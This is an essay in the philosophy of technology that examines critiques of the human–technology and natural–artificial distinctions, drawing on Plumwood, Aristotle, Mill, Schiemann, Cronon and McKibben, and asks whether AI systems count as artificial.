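# Critiques of the human–technology and natural–artificial divides, and what they imply about AI as a threat

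## Two divisions and what makes them dualist

Much Western thinking about technology relies on two divisions, one between human beings and the tools and machines they use, and another between nature and the things people make. Over the past century, philosophers of several schools have attacked both, arguing that nobody can understand human beings apart from their technology, or that no sharp line separates a city from the rest of the natural world. Some writers conclude that if artificial intelligence is not separate from human beings, it cannot be a separate threat to them.

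Many of the arguments come from phenomenology, the philosophical study of how things appear in experience and what makes that experience possible. De Boer and Zwier (2024) give an example in *Phenomenology and the Philosophy of Technology*. A person who walks into a classroom sees at once which table is the lecturer's and where she is supposed to sit, rather than fifty similar objects and one that faces the other way. Phenomenologists use the word "intentionality" to mean that experience or thought is directed towards something, not that something is done on purpose. A botanist who identifies an oak and a cyclist who swerves round it are directed at the same tree in different ways. Postphenomenology, which the American philosopher Don Ihde began in the 1970s, studies how particular technologies shape the relation between people and the world.

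"Technology" is a loose word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* uses it for all the fabricated means that people use for practical ends, and for the ways of devising and producing them. The products of technology are artefacts, which are things that an agent has made or modified on purpose, usually for some use.

### A pacemaker, a dam and a stone

A surgeon has implanted a battery-powered pacemaker under the skin below a woman's collarbone and run a wire from it through a vein into her heart. When her heart beats too slowly, the device sends a pulse that makes the muscle contract. Whether the pacemaker is part of her depends on where a person ends. If everything inside her skin is part of her, then the pacemaker is, but so is a coin she has swallowed. If only living tissue counts, the pacemaker is not part of her, but neither is the enamel on her teeth.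 Perhaps anything that helps keep her alive counts, but then a ventilator beside her hospital bed would, it seems, be part of her as well as the pacemaker.

Whether her heartbeat is natural is a different question. The muscle contracts as any heart muscle does, but a factory-made device triggers some beats and her own tissue triggers others, so the answer might change from one second to the next.

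The two questions need separate answers because the two divisions are independent. Her heart is natural and part of her; a screwdriver is artificial and not part of anyone. If those were the only combinations, one line would do. But a prosthetic leg is artificial and may well be part of the person who walks on it. The French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty made a similar point about a blind person's cane. In de Boer and Zwier's account of his view, a practised user takes the cane into the body schema, the unreflective sense of one's surroundings and of what one can do in them. That is a claim about how experience works, and it leaves open whether the cane is part of the person in any further sense. There is also the reverse combination: a stone that someone picks up off a beach to crack a nut is natural, yet it serves as a tool. (A definition of technology as *fabricated* means would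 leave the stone out, which says something about how much hangs on the definition.)

A beaver dam separates the divisions in another way, because it raises a question about the line between natural and artificial but not about the line between human and technology. Beavers cut branches, drag them to the stream and pack them with mud, so the dam is plainly built. Whether they build on purpose, as the word "artefact" requires, is disputed. If they do, some artefacts have no human maker. Even if they do not, the dam is a construction without a human maker, so "built" cannot simply mean "made by humans".

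The Australian philosopher Val Plumwood helps explain why people so often treat the two divisions as one. In *Feminism and the Mastery of Nature* (1993), she calls background assumptions that map one pair of opposites onto another "linking postulates". For example, the belief that all humans and only humans have culture turns the contrast between culture and nature into a contrast between humans and nature.

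At least two such assumptions connect the human–technology and natural–artificial divisions, and they conflict. The first is that the artificial is whatever humans make, which groups technology with humanity, apart from nature. The second is that human beings are organisms and machines are not, which groups humanity with nature, apart from technology. Someone who holds both assumptions puts human beings on both sides of the line between natural and artificial. Beavers also build, which challenges the idea that only humans do, and prostheses challenge the idea that nothing artificial belongs to a human being.

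### From distinction to dualism

None of this shows that drawing the lines is wrong. Plumwood doubts that people could manage at all if they gave up every contrast she criticises. Two things are distinct if one has a single characteristic that the other lacks. A dualism goes further by treating them as wholly different in kind, defining one by what it lacks, and ranking them. On Plumwood's account, it grows out of a relationship in which one party depends on another, dominates it, and denies the dependence. She also separates dualism from plain hierarchy, since people can see a hierarchy as contingent and open to change, whereas a dualism makes the ranking look like part of the nature of the things ranked.

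Plumwood's historical example is a passage in Aristotle's *Politics* that defends slavery. Aristotle moves from the rule of soul over body to that of humans over animals, men over women, and finally masters over slaves, using each ranking to support the next. Plumwood thinks the contrast between reason and nature connects such rankings. She considers this contrast ancient, but thinks the one between human and nature became a dualism mainly in modern, post-Enlightenment thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Environmental Philosophy* similarly lists a dualism of culture and nature, and a belief in a deep divide between humans and the rest of nature, among the features of canonical Western philosophy that feminist environmental philosophers challenge.

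Plumwood describes five marks of a dualism. Two of them deny the connection between the sides.

Backgrounding means relying on something while refusing to notice that reliance. Her main example is women's repetitive daily work, which keeps a household and a society running while the men who benefit consider it unworthy of attention. A company does something similar to nature when it enters the price of timber in its accounts but nothing for the soil and rain that grew it.

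Radical exclusion, which Plumwood also calls hyperseparation, means magnifying the differences between two sides and dismissing what they share. She takes an example from the memoir of Booker T. Washington, who was born into slavery in the United States. Slave-owners kept their own houses exaggeratedly clean and gave the slaves no means to wash, then took the dirt as evidence that slaves were like animals. Philosophers use the same method, though less cruelly, when they define human beings by reason alone and treat hunger, sleep and birth as incidental because animals have them too.

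The other three marks deny that the lower side is anything in its own right. Incorporation, or relational definition, means describing it only by reference to the upper side, usually as a lack. Plumwood quotes the Tunisian-born writer Albert Memmi on colonists who described the colonised by listing what they were not. "Wilderness", in the sense of land without people, also defines the land by a lack. Instrumentalism means valuing the lower side only for its use, as when people judge a "good wife" or a "good worker" by service to someone else, or grade a pasture only by the weight of beef it yields. Homogenisation means ignoring the differences within the lower side. Plumwood remembered this from her teenage years in post-war Australia, where English speakers lumped together immigrants from many countries and heard all their languages as jabbering. Someone who declares himself for or against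 "technology" can similarly ignore the differences between a spoon, a vaccine and a guided missile.

Plumwood calls these a family of features. She does not say how many a division must have to count as a dualism, so the charge is easy to make and rather hard to refute. The environmental writer Janis Birkeland objected that Plumwood's book gave the relation of master and slave the place that belonged to gender. Plumwood (1996), in *Does Ecofeminism Need the Master Subject?*, replied that "mastery" names a general position, and that domination by sex, race or species is a form of it, as red and blue are forms of colour. Many pairs can therefore fit the pattern, and it is fair to ask whether a new one does.

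The division between nature and the human world fits Plumwood's account of dualism fairly well. The division between human and technology fits only in part, because the mark of instrumentalism is hard to apply to it. Plumwood's remedy for instrumentalism is to recognise the other side as a centre of needs and striving with its own ends. A forest full of animals contains many such centres, but a screwdriver contains none, so a person who values it only for its use makes no mistake. The complaint about instrumentalism therefore applies to an artefact only if we can show that it has needs or ends. Backgrounding, radical exclusion and homogenisation carry over more easily, because they involve errors of fact as well as injustice. For example, a mathematician who credits a proof to unaided thought, forgetting the notation and paper he needed to find it, wrongs nobody but is mistaken about how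 he found it.

The human is usually ranked above the technological, but the ranking of the natural and the artificial varies. "Natural" on a food packet is praise, while "raw material" describes nature as not yet worth having. Plumwood warns that reversing a ranking leaves the dualism in place. Her targets are feminists who accept that women are closer to nature and that nature is the opposite of reason, and then declare nature the better of the two. The figure of the "noble savage" has the same fault. Europeans who were disgusted with civilisation credited him with every virtue it lacked, while those who were proud of it credited him with none, and both descriptions were about Europe. By the same reasoning, a person who always prefers the natural to the artificial may be as much of a dualist as an engineer who sees a valley as an empty site.

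Plumwood's most ambitious claim is about logic. In classical logic, the standard textbook system, not-*p* covers everything in the universe that *p* does not. It has no content of its own, which looks to her like relational definition and homogenisation. Classical logic also allows any statement to follow from *p* and not-*p* together, so combining them makes the system useless, and she compares this with radical exclusion. She points instead to relevant logic, a family of systems in which a contradiction does not entail everything and the negation of *A* can mean something like "the other side" of a thing, with its own character.

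The comparison is less damaging to classical logic than she suggests. Classical negation is symmetrical because *p* is equivalent to not-not-*p*, so we could equally start from not-*p* and define *p* as the remainder. The formalism puts neither at the centre, and without a ranking there is no dualism in her own sense. The comparison is still a useful warning about definitions. If "natural" means only "not made by people", the word covers tapeworms, quarks and the rings of Saturn, and we learn nothing from it about what they have in common.

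Anyone persuaded that a dualism has exaggerated a difference may want to abolish the difference. Plumwood calls this strategy merger, and she rejects it. She argues that dualisms usually distort real differences rather than invent them, so a critic who erases the boundary loses the real difference along with the distortion. Her five marks of dualism support the same conclusion. A critic has to insist on continuity and dependence to counter backgrounding and radical exclusion, and on the lower side's independence and difference to counter the other three marks. Merger allows the critic to do the first but not the second.

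### Four claims a critic can make

A critic of either division could therefore be claiming any of several things. In rough order from weak to strong, they are:

1. The line is vague.
2. The line carries no moral weight.
3. Each side depends on the other.
4. There is no line.

The order goes by how much of the ordinary picture the critic asks people to give up. None of the claims proves the next.

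Reasonable tests of what belongs to a person disagree about the pacemaker, which is good evidence that the boundary is vague. But nearly every useful word, including "hill" and "adult", has borderline cases, and a distinction can be real despite them. Noon is still different from midnight even though dusk is neither clearly day nor clearly night.

Vagueness also doesn't show that a distinction is morally unimportant. Childhood shades gradually into adulthood, yet a great deal rightly depends on the difference. Sharpness doesn't show importance either, since the line between odd and even numbers is sharp and has no moral importance. To show that a distinction has no moral importance, a critic needs cases that differ only in which side they fall on. Vitamin C from an orange and vitamin C from a factory are the same molecule, and if both samples are equally pure, it is hard to see why anyone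 should prefer one on moral grounds. This argument is a good one for vitamin C, but extending it to forests or human embryos would take further argument, because their natural and artificial versions may differ in history or effects, and people may have reason to care about those differences.

Critics do not always say which kind of dependence they mean. The woman depends causally on her pacemaker, as she does on oxygen, and few people conclude that oxygen is part of her. A stronger claim is that technology helped make human beings what they are, so that humans of our sort would not have existed without it. A third kind of dependence is conceptual, in that "natural" may have a meaning only by contrast with "artificial". Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the others. All three also presuppose two things that stand in a relation, just as a landlord cannot be a landlord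 without a tenant, yet they remain two people with different interests.

Interdependence, however strong, does not show that there is no line between two sides, because there must be two sides for them to depend on each other. A critic who wants to make that strongest claim needs a different argument. One is absorption, which holds that everything is natural because human beings evolved and their works are the works of an evolved animal. But "natural" then no longer distinguishes anything, and people will still want a word for the difference between a dam of sticks and a dam of concrete. The other is to show that no property or cluster of properties sorts the clear cases, which is much harder than producing a few hard cases.

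Plumwood defends interdependence and argues against erasing the division. Other critics are less careful, and often start from borderline cases or facts about dependence and conclude that the division does not exist. The test for each argument is which of the four claims its premises support.

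## What separates the natural from the artificial

In the *Physics*, Aristotle distinguished natural things from made things by whether they have a source of change and rest within themselves. By change he meant growth, shrinkage and alteration as well as movement from place to place. Animals, plants and the four simple bodies (earth, fire, air and water) have such a source, so an acorn may grow into an oak without anyone's help. A bed or a coat has none, since its form came from a carpenter or a tailor.

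Aristotle qualifies this at once. He thought that heavy bodies fall through a tendency of their own, so a bed thrown out of a window falls because it is made of wood, not because it is a bed. One object can therefore be natural under one description and artificial under another. The inner source must also belong to the thing by more than coincidence. When a doctor cures himself, the source of the cure lies inside the patient, but only because the patient happens to be a doctor.

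Aristotle reports a thought experiment by an earlier Greek thinker, Antiphon. If a wooden bed were buried and the rotting wood could still send up a shoot, the shoot would grow into wood, not another bed. Antiphon concluded that the bed's real nature was the wood and that its arrangement as a bed was incidental. Aristotle kept the example but resisted the conclusion. He argued that if a thing's nature is shown by what it gives rise to, then the human form must belong to human nature, because human beings give rise to human beings and not merely to flesh and bone. He held that the form of a living thing is its nature even more than its matter is.

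For Aristotle, art (*techne*, which covers carpentry and medicine as well as sculpture) partly completes what nature cannot finish and partly imitates it. A doctor who sets a broken bone helps the body towards a state it was already tending to. As for imitation, Aristotle argues that if houses grew, they would go through the same steps that builders now take, because in both cases each step serves the next. Höfele (2023), in *Digital Anthropocene*, points out that Aristotle, unlike Plato, does not treat imitation as a reason to place the artificial below the natural. Aristotle still puts nature first, but in his account art and nature have so much in common that the division lacks the radical exclusion Plumwood counts among the marks of a dualism.

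Animals that build are an awkward case. Spiders and swallows work without art or deliberation, so Aristotle says their webs and nests come about by nature and for an end. But a web does not grow or mend itself. He seems to count it as natural because of what the spider is, not because of anything in the web.

The simple bodies are the weakest part of the scheme. In modern physics, a stone falls because it and the Earth attract each other, so the source of its motion is not in the stone alone. Without an inner tendency to fall, a pebble has no more of an inner source of change than a brick does. The criterion then separates only things that grow and repair themselves from everything else. This is roughly the distinction between living and non-living things, which philosophers have also tried to draw by metabolism, and it differs from the distinction between natural and artificial things.

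### Mill's dilemma

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished two senses of the word "nature" in his 1874 essay *Nature*. In one sense, nature is everything that happens and the powers that cause it. A ship floats by the same laws as a tree blown into the water by the wind, and corn in a field grows by the same laws as a wild strawberry. Mill argued that people can only move things so that existing powers act on one another, and that even the intelligence that plans the move is a power of nature. In the other sense, nature is only what happens without human action.

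Mill argued that the old advice to follow nature is not worth giving in either sense of the word. If nature is everything, nobody can fail to follow it, and swallowing poison conforms to its laws as fully as eating dinner. If nature is what happens without human action, every deliberate act departs from it, including ploughing a field and putting on clothes, though Mill allows that instinctive acts might count as part of the natural order. Since people approve of bridges, lightning rods and drained marshes, they do not believe that the natural course of things is always best. He thinks people should instead study nature so that they know which of its laws to use. A man crossing a narrow bridge without a parapet, for example, does well to consider the laws of balance as well as the law of gravitation.

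The dilemma also applies to claims that give no advice. The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík, for instance, regards artificial intelligence as natural. This is true in Mill's wide sense, but nerve gas is natural in that sense too. It is false in the narrow sense, because AI systems exist only through human action. A claim like Havlík's needs a third sense of "natural" to be both true and informative.

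Mill undermined the idea that something deserves approval merely for being natural, but he did not show that natural and artificial things are no different. His own narrow definition distinguishes them. Even his argument about approval has a gap, since he admits that the word "nature" has senses beyond his two, and Aristotle's is another. In Aristotle's sense, a surgeon setting a bone follows nature even though she acts deliberately, because she helps the body do what it tends to do. This reply to Mill requires a theory of what bodies *properly* tend to do, because tumours also grow from an inner source.

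### Three modern criteria and six hard cases

Mill's narrow definition of nature combines two different tests. He writes that nature is what takes place "without the agency, or without the voluntary and intentional agency, of man". A carpenter sawing a plank makes sawdust without intending to, so the sawdust is unnatural by the first test but natural by the second.

Modern discussions use both tests and add another. One criterion is origin, which makes a thing artificial if human action brought it into being. Another is intention, which requires that a maker meant to produce a thing of that kind. This excludes sawdust and exhaust fumes but might include the work of an animal that plans. The remaining criterion is modification, or how far someone has changed a thing from what it would otherwise have been. This makes artificiality a matter of degree, so a gravel path can be more artificial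 than a trodden one.

A volcano is natural and a toaster is artificial by any of these criteria. Six harder cases, including the beaver dam, the dog and the synthetic diamond, do not all get the same classification under every criterion. A synthetic diamond is real diamond, a crystal of carbon that a manufacturer has grown in a press or a gas-filled chamber.

In a 2007 essay, the French anthropologist Dan Sperber discussed seedless grapes. A vine without proper seeds can hardly spread by itself, but people like the fruit and grow new vines from cuttings. Seedlessness therefore both pleases people and helps the plant multiply. Sperber took such cases as a reason to doubt that "artefact" is a useful scientific category.

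Xenobots are clumps of living frog cells, less than a millimetre across, that Sam Kriegman and colleagues described in 2020. A computer program simulated many arrangements of skin and heart-muscle cells, kept the ones that moved best, varied them and repeated the process. The researchers then took cells from frog embryos, without altering their genes, and shaped them by hand to match the best designs. The muscle cells contracted, and some of the clumps crawled along the bottom of a dish.

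A neural network like those behind today's chatbots is a program containing a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers choose its general layout, supply the data and write a procedure that compares the network's output with a target and adjusts the values to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network can translate text or write computer code. No engineer set the values by hand, and nobody can predict from the procedure everything the network will do.

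| Case | Inner source of change | Origin in human making | Maker's intention | Degree of modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver dam | None of its own, though Aristotle would say it comes about by nature | Natural | Disputed, since beavers may not plan | Moderate: cut branches and packed mud |
| Seedless grapes | Natural: the vine grows by itself | Mixed: mutation, then human propagation | Largely artificial: growers chose the trait | Slight |
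| Dog | Natural | Mixed: wolf ancestry and human breeding | Artificial for pedigree breeds, doubtful for the first dogs | Slight in some breeds, large in a pug |
| Synthetic diamond | Same as a mined diamond | Artificial | Artificial | Large against the raw carbon, almost none against a mined diamond |
| Xenobot | Natural in its cells, not in their arrangement | Artificial, from natural cells | Artificial, though a program found the shape | Genes unchanged, body wholly new |
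| Trained neural network | Artificial | Artificial | Artificial as a whole, though nobody chose every ability | Very large |

The criteria conflict most clearly over the synthetic diamond. It is clearly artificial by origin and intention, but no test of inner change can distinguish it from a mined diamond. Its degree of modification depends on whether the starting point is raw carbon or a mined diamond, and both are reasonable choices. A landscape that engineers have restored to an earlier state raises the same difficulty. People who care whether a diamond is natural therefore seem to care about its history, since the stone itself is no different.

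The criteria conflict the other way for dogs and grapes, which grow on their own but have been shaped by people. A pug grows, heals and digests by itself, as a wolf does, but people bred it to have a flat face. The beaver dam shows that human origin and intention are separate criteria. It is natural if only things made by humans are artificial, but if anything made on purpose is artificial, the dam may be too, provided beavers build on purpose.

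The trained network is, rather surprisingly, one of the easier cases. The only complication is that it may have abilities its developers did not intend. For example, they meant to build a system that was good at predicting text, but may not have meant it to be good at chess. By the criterion of intention, its chess ability is a by-product, like the sawdust from making a bed. But an unplanned ability does not make the network natural, any more than the sawdust makes the bed natural.

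Höfele argues instead that AI systems cannot count simply as natural or artificial in Aristotle's sense, and that they unsettle the whole division. Aristotle's point, though, is that no artificial product contains the source of its own production. A supporter of Höfele might say that a network seems to have an inner source of change, because its behaviour comes from values inside it that no person wrote, but a clock also runs by a spring inside it. Today's networks still depend on people to set up the training, supply the machines and pay for the electricity. If AI systems came to design and build their successors without this help, the argument from Aristotle would be weaker. Even then, people would have started the chain, and the origin criterion would need a rule about how long a chain can be while its products still count as artificial.

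### Schiemann's defence of the distinction

Philosophers who want to keep the distinction can concede most of this. In *Trotz alledem* ("In spite of everything"), the German philosopher Gregor Schiemann defends what he calls the classical distinction between nature and technology. He accepts that it is becoming difficult to apply in more and more areas and may one day apply to nothing, but he denies that this has happened yet.

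He distinguishes technology from nature by origin. Technology is whatever came about through instrumental action, meaning action taken as a means to some end. Something belongs to nature if nobody can show convincingly, with the scientific knowledge and methods of the time, that human action produced it. On this definition no object is purely technical, since even a microchip consists of atoms that occur in nature. Most of what surrounds us is both natural and technical, and very few objects on the Earth's surface, such as minerals and lava, are purely natural.

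Schiemann distinguishes two ways in which a thing can be both natural and artificial. In some things the natural and artificial components remain separable. In a wooden bed, for example, the wood is natural and the shaping and joining are artificial. In other things the components fuse. When a breeder or a geneticist changes a living thing, it goes on developing by itself, and after a while no one can tell which features of its development come from the intervention and which from the disposition it already had. Schiemann reserves the word "hybrid" for these fused cases. The French philosopher Bruno Latour uses it more widely, and Schiemann objects that if beds and electric motors are hybrids too, the word applies to almost everything people have access to and no longer distinguishes the cases where the boundary has broken down.

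In this vocabulary the dog and the grapes are hybrids, while the diamond and the network are not. The xenobot perhaps starts like the bed, as natural material in an artificial arrangement, and becomes a hybrid as its cells heal together and go on living. The xenobot also fits Schiemann's claim that technology has so far modified life without creating it.

Even with a hybrid, people can often find out that somebody intervened. Schiemann's example is the "cancer mouse", which the American theorist Donna Haraway used to argue that the difference between natural and artificial had become thoroughly ambiguous. Scientists at Harvard altered the animal's genes so that it would reliably develop breast cancer, and the university patented it. Schiemann replies that a layperson can still see that it is a living animal that someone has badly damaged, and that a comparison with unaltered mice shows what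 was done to it. He adds that we pity the mouse because it is an organism that is suffering, and organisms suffer as wholes even in the most technical laboratories.

He arranges all these objects on a continuum, from things humans have hardly influenced to things in which humans have worked everything but the elementary matter. Objects near either end are usually easy to classify. Those towards the middle are harder, although their origin may still decide the classification. He assigns an English landscape garden to nature because its plants evolved, and a factory-made flavouring to technology even when it is chemically identical to the natural one.

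Schiemann makes the familiar reply that borderline cases do not abolish a line, but adds that critics who cite hybrids as evidence that the distinction has collapsed are still relying on it. A hybrid is by definition a mixture of natural and technical components, so nobody can describe one without using both words.

The distinction also has a practical use. Schiemann regards the changing climate as perhaps the largest hybrid on Earth, because human-caused warming is not confined to a separate part of the atmosphere. But scientists can run climate models with and without human influence and compare the results. Without such a comparison, nobody could establish who was responsible for the warming or what would have to stop. Intention would be the wrong criterion for this purpose, since hardly anyone who burned coal meant to warm the planet.

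However, Schiemann's definition makes naturalness depend on what investigators can prove. If a laboratory sold a synthetic diamond that no existing instrument could tell from a mined one, and destroyed its records, the stone would count as natural until someone built a better instrument. Schiemann accepts such a result for the flavouring, which he would assign to nature if nobody knew that a factory had made it. It would be better to say that the flavouring was artificial all along, because losing the evidence of a thing's origin does not change the origin. Whether human action can be proved is still a good test for deciding when to *call* something natural.

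Another objection comes from anthropology. Philippe Descola reports that societies in Asia, Australia and South America have developed no distinction comparable to the Western one between nature and culture, where culture includes technology. Schiemann grants that, if Descola is right, the distinction is not universal. He replies that Western technology reaches those societies anyway, and that people who want to resist it are better placed to do so if they at least understand the terms. This is a reason to understand the distinction, but not to think that it divides up the world correctly. A distinction can still be accurate without being universal, as the one between mammals and other animals is, even though many languages have had no word for mammals.

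### Harman's flattening

The American philosopher Graham Harman tries to flatten the division between natural and artificial, starting with Aristotle's account of motion. Aristotle distinguished natural motion, such as a heavy body falling towards the centre of the Earth, from violent motion, which is imposed by an outside cause. Modern physics drops this distinction and applies the same laws to stones, planets and cannonballs. Harman concludes that it leaves little room for a difference between natural and artificial forces.

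He is right about forces, but defenders of the distinction have known this for a long time. Schiemann gives much the same history, in which Galileo saw that it was absurd to exempt machines from the laws of nature and Descartes treated machines as part of nature. After that, the distinction could no longer depend on how things work, so Schiemann bases it on how they came about. A forged banknote differs from a genuine one in the same way, by its origin, although both obey the same physics.

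Harman has a better argument about what is real. Aristotle sometimes says that everything is equally a substance, meaning a thing that exists in its own right. Elsewhere he uses nature as the test, and says everyone agrees that animals, plants, fire and water are substances, while beds are at best doubtful. Harman thinks the whole tradition Aristotle began, down to Leibniz and beyond, uses nature this way to separate the real from the unreal. In Harman's own philosophy, object-oriented ontology, a hammer and an oak are equally objects.

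Harman is right to reject the idea that artificial things are less real than natural ones. A bed is no less real than the tree it came from, and anyone who dismisses artefacts as mere arrangements of matter has to explain why an oak is not one too. But, as Plumwood argued of dualisms, a real difference can remain after the ranking is rejected, and natural and artificial things still differ in origin.

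### The "artificial" in artificial intelligence

The plainest reading of "artificial intelligence" is intelligence that people made. Pajo (2026) defends this reading in *Artificial Intelligence Is Intelligence That Is Built, Not Born* and treats natural intelligence as a property of biology. This reading uses the origin criterion, which a trained network meets.

The word "artificial" has more than one ordinary use. Artificial light is real light that people produce, while an artificial flower only imitates a flower. Artificial intelligence could likewise be intelligence that people have produced, or an imitation of it. The word's meaning cannot settle which it is, although people sometimes argue as if it could. John McCarthy and his co-authors also left the question open in their 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. They conjectured that a machine could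 "simulate" every feature of intelligence.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026) thinks the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. The proposal covered programming languages, computational complexity, neural networks and machines that improve themselves. She also objects that calling the central claim a conjecture excused its authors from supporting it. If she is right about the term, it makes more sense to ask whether a particular system is artificial than whether "AI" is, which is a reason to include a trained network in the table rather than AI in general.

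Other writers object to the contrast the word implies. The Hegel scholar Katherine Everitt argues in *Intelligence is Always Artificial* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that all intelligence is artificial. For Hegel, nature is brute external matter, whereas intelligence involves stepping back from oneself and from what is given. "Artificial" comes from a Latin word for craft, and people learn a craft by repetition until it becomes second nature. Everitt concludes that present AI is not artificial enough to be intelligent, because a program cannot violate its own programming.

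Everitt's conclusion depends on a shift in the meaning of "artificial". If the artificial is what a learner acquires by repeated practice, a network trained over millions of rounds looks like a good example. Everitt gets the opposite result by also requiring that an artificial thing can stand back from itself, which is a theory of intelligence and not part of what "artificial" means. Her premise that the system cannot leave its programming is also unclear. As a reader replied beneath the essay, programmers write the training procedure but do not specify the particular values that result from it, so Everitt needs to explain which of these she means by "programming".

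In *What is artificial about artificial intelligence?*, Dekeyser and Whitehead want to drop the word "artificial". They begin with its plain definition, made by humans, which fits artificial turf but not grass. In the phrase "artificial intelligence", they argue, the word has come to mean "non-human", and so suggests that human intelligence owes nothing to technology. Yet people think with the help of language, writing and libraries, so they conclude that all intelligence is artificial.

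Their complaint about the suggestion is fair, but the last step of the argument does not follow, because something can depend on artefacts without being one. A historian's intelligence depends on archives, but that does not mean anyone manufactured the historian.

Dekeyser and Whitehead also worry about the political effects of thinking of AI as something apart from humanity. People may believe it is free of human failings, or forget that companies make and remake it and conclude that regulating it is futile. They propose the term "augmented intelligence" instead, to describe a two-way process in which AI informs human thought and human knowledge continues to shape AI. The worry is reasonable, but the remedy is odd because "artificial" ordinarily means that somebody made the thing, which is the fact they want people to remember, and "augmented" leaves it out.

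## Ecological arguments against a separate nature

Schiemann allows that the distinction between nature and technology may one day apply to nothing. The American journalist Bill McKibben (1989), in *The End of Nature*, had already announced that the day had come. He described walking in the woods behind his house in the Adirondack Mountains of New York State, where he could forget other people until someone started a chain saw farther down the valley. The saw did not drive the animals away, but it ended his feeling of being in a separate world. McKibben thought that carbon dioxide had made the noise permanent, because it would change temperature and rainfall even in forests where the law forbids anyone to fell a tree. His argument runs as follows:

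1. Nature is a world independent of human beings.
2. By changing the atmosphere, human beings have changed the weather everywhere on Earth.
3. Whatever they have changed in this way is no longer independent of them.
4. Therefore nothing on Earth is nature any more.

McKibben argues that rain used to be independent of people but is now something they cause, like smog and traffic noise. A waterfall he had once admired in flood began to look to him like the spillway of a reservoir.

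Climate scientists have since put the second premise beyond reasonable doubt. The third is weaker, because "independent" can mean either unaffected or uncontrolled. People have affected the rain, but nobody controls it, and McKibben admits he had no more power over it than before. He thought rain and sunlight might become more important forces in people's lives. People can therefore help cause something without controlling it, and their influence can make it more dangerous to them.

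In *The Trouble with Wilderness; or, Getting Back to the Wrong Nature*, the historian William Cronon (1995) objected to the first premise. He thought McKibben's claim that nature had ended depended on assuming that nature must be pristine, whereas people have altered their surroundings for as long as there are records of people. Cronon added that if nature dies wherever people enter it, people could save it only by killing themselves.

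This is a little unfair to McKibben. On a walk along a creek near his house, he passed kitchen chairs that a neighbour had put out for fishing, the rusty pipes of an old mill, and farms that had gone back to forest because the growing season was too short. He and his wife had once brewed beer from a hop vine planted there about a century earlier. These remains almost comforted him, because nature had outlasted the people who tried to change it. He wants the largest forces, such as the weather, to lie beyond human reach, and a ruined mill doesn't threaten that. People wouldn't have to die out to satisfy him either, since they could in principle live in the woods without warming the planet.

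Even if McKibben's argument succeeds, it does not count against the distinction between natural and artificial things. He believes that the distinction is real and important, and that everything on Earth has now gone from natural to artificial. A category can still be meaningful when nothing is left in it, as with an extinct species. His argument therefore supports none of the four claims that a critic of the distinction might make.

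### Weighing what people have made

Elhacham, Ben-Uri and colleagues (2020), in *Global human-made mass exceeds all living biomass*, compared existing estimates of the dry weight of all living things, about 1.1 trillion tonnes, with the weight of all the solid, lifeless objects that people have made and still use. For these objects they had yearly figures from 1900 onwards, extrapolated from 2015. They estimated that human-made mass overtook living mass in 2020, give or take six years, after running 10,000 simulations to see how far errors in the estimates could shift the date.

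In 1900, human-made mass was 3% of living mass. It has since doubled about every twenty years, and by the time of the study it was growing by 30 billion tonnes a year, or more than the body weight of every living person each week. Most human-made mass is concrete and gravel. Buildings and infrastructure weigh about 1,100 billion tonnes, compared with 900 billion for trees and shrubs. All the plastic in use or thrown away weighs twice as much as all land and sea animals.

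The date of the crossover depends on the definitions. Counting the water in living things moves it to about 2037, or to about 2031 if demolished buildings and other waste also count. By dry weight with waste included, it happened in about 2013. Elhacham and colleagues also had to classify mixed cases. They counted rice fields and cattle as living mass, although people plant rice and breed cattle, and they counted a roof beam as human-made, although its wood grew. They left out the soil and rock that builders and miners dig up but do not use.

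These figures show how much people have built, but they do little to support McKibben's argument. The study covers only solid objects, so it leaves out the carbon dioxide that, on his view, ended nature. A better sign of human influence, which the study mentions in passing, is that people have roughly halved the mass of the world's plants since agriculture began. The study also cannot show that there is no line between the living world and the human-made one, because comparing their masses requires first deciding what belongs to each.

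### Wilderness and the people who lived there

Cronon's main subject is the idea of wilderness. In the eighteenth century, he writes, English speakers used the word for desolate, barren land, and its nearest synonym was "waste". By 1869 the naturalist John Muir was comparing the Sierra Nevada favourably with descriptions of heaven. Cronon traces the change to the Romantic doctrine of the sublime and the American myth of the frontier. The doctrine led people to look for God in vast and frightening landscapes, so the first American national parks had mountains, canyons and waterfalls, and no swamp became a park until the Everglades did in the 1940s. In the frontier myth, settlers became free and vigorous by leaving civilisation behind.

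The United States created many of the parks soon after the last Indian wars, in which it had forced the inhabitants onto reservations, and tourists then mistook the land for untouched country. The Blackfeet gave up land that is now in Glacier National Park on condition that they could keep hunting there, but people were still accusing them of poaching on it when Cronon was writing.

His argument can be set out in four steps:

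1. People who call land "wilderness" treat the absence of human beings as what makes it natural.
2. People have lived in or used most of this land, and governments emptied some of it by force.
3. Anyone who judges land by the absence of people has no standard for the places where people live.
4. Therefore the idea of wilderness is both inaccurate and a poor guide to how people should treat the rest of nature.

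The third premise matters most. Dave Foreman, a founder of the radical environmental group Earth First!, wrote that issues affecting only human beings "pale in comparison" with preserving wildness. Cronon replies that this view leaves out inner-city children with lead poisoning. It also doesn't help a farmer, who has to use land, to use it well.

The second premise is true of Yosemite but not of the interior of Antarctica, where nobody lived before the twentieth century. Even in North America, a forest that people occasionally burned for hunting is much less altered than a car park. Someone could therefore give up the idea of *untouched* land and still value land more the less people have changed it. Some reasons for protecting large roadless areas also don't depend on Romantic ideas about nature. For example, some species need a lot of room to breed, and Cronon grants that biologists can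 properly ask how much.

Cronon does not want to abolish the parks, or the distinction between people and everything else. He compares a tree in a garden with a tree in an ancient forest. Both could have grown from the same seed, and the gardener can claim credit only for where the garden tree stands and perhaps for its shape. Both trees have an existence of their own that deserves respect, and both now depend on human care. Cronon says it is crucial to honour the nonhuman world as one that people did not create, with interests that may differ from theirs. Like Plumwood, he criticises a ranking without denying the difference it is based on. His argument supports the claim that the line between the wild tree and the planted one carries little moral weight of its own, but not the claim that no such line exists.

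In *Ecology without Nature* (2007), the literary theorist Timothy Morton argues that the idea of nature gets in the way of ecological thought because it makes the surrounding world into an object that people admire from a distance. Morton compares this to the way men have put women on a pedestal without treating them any better. Morton also examines the literary techniques that nature writers use to create the impression of direct contact with a place, such as describing the snow that is falling as they write.

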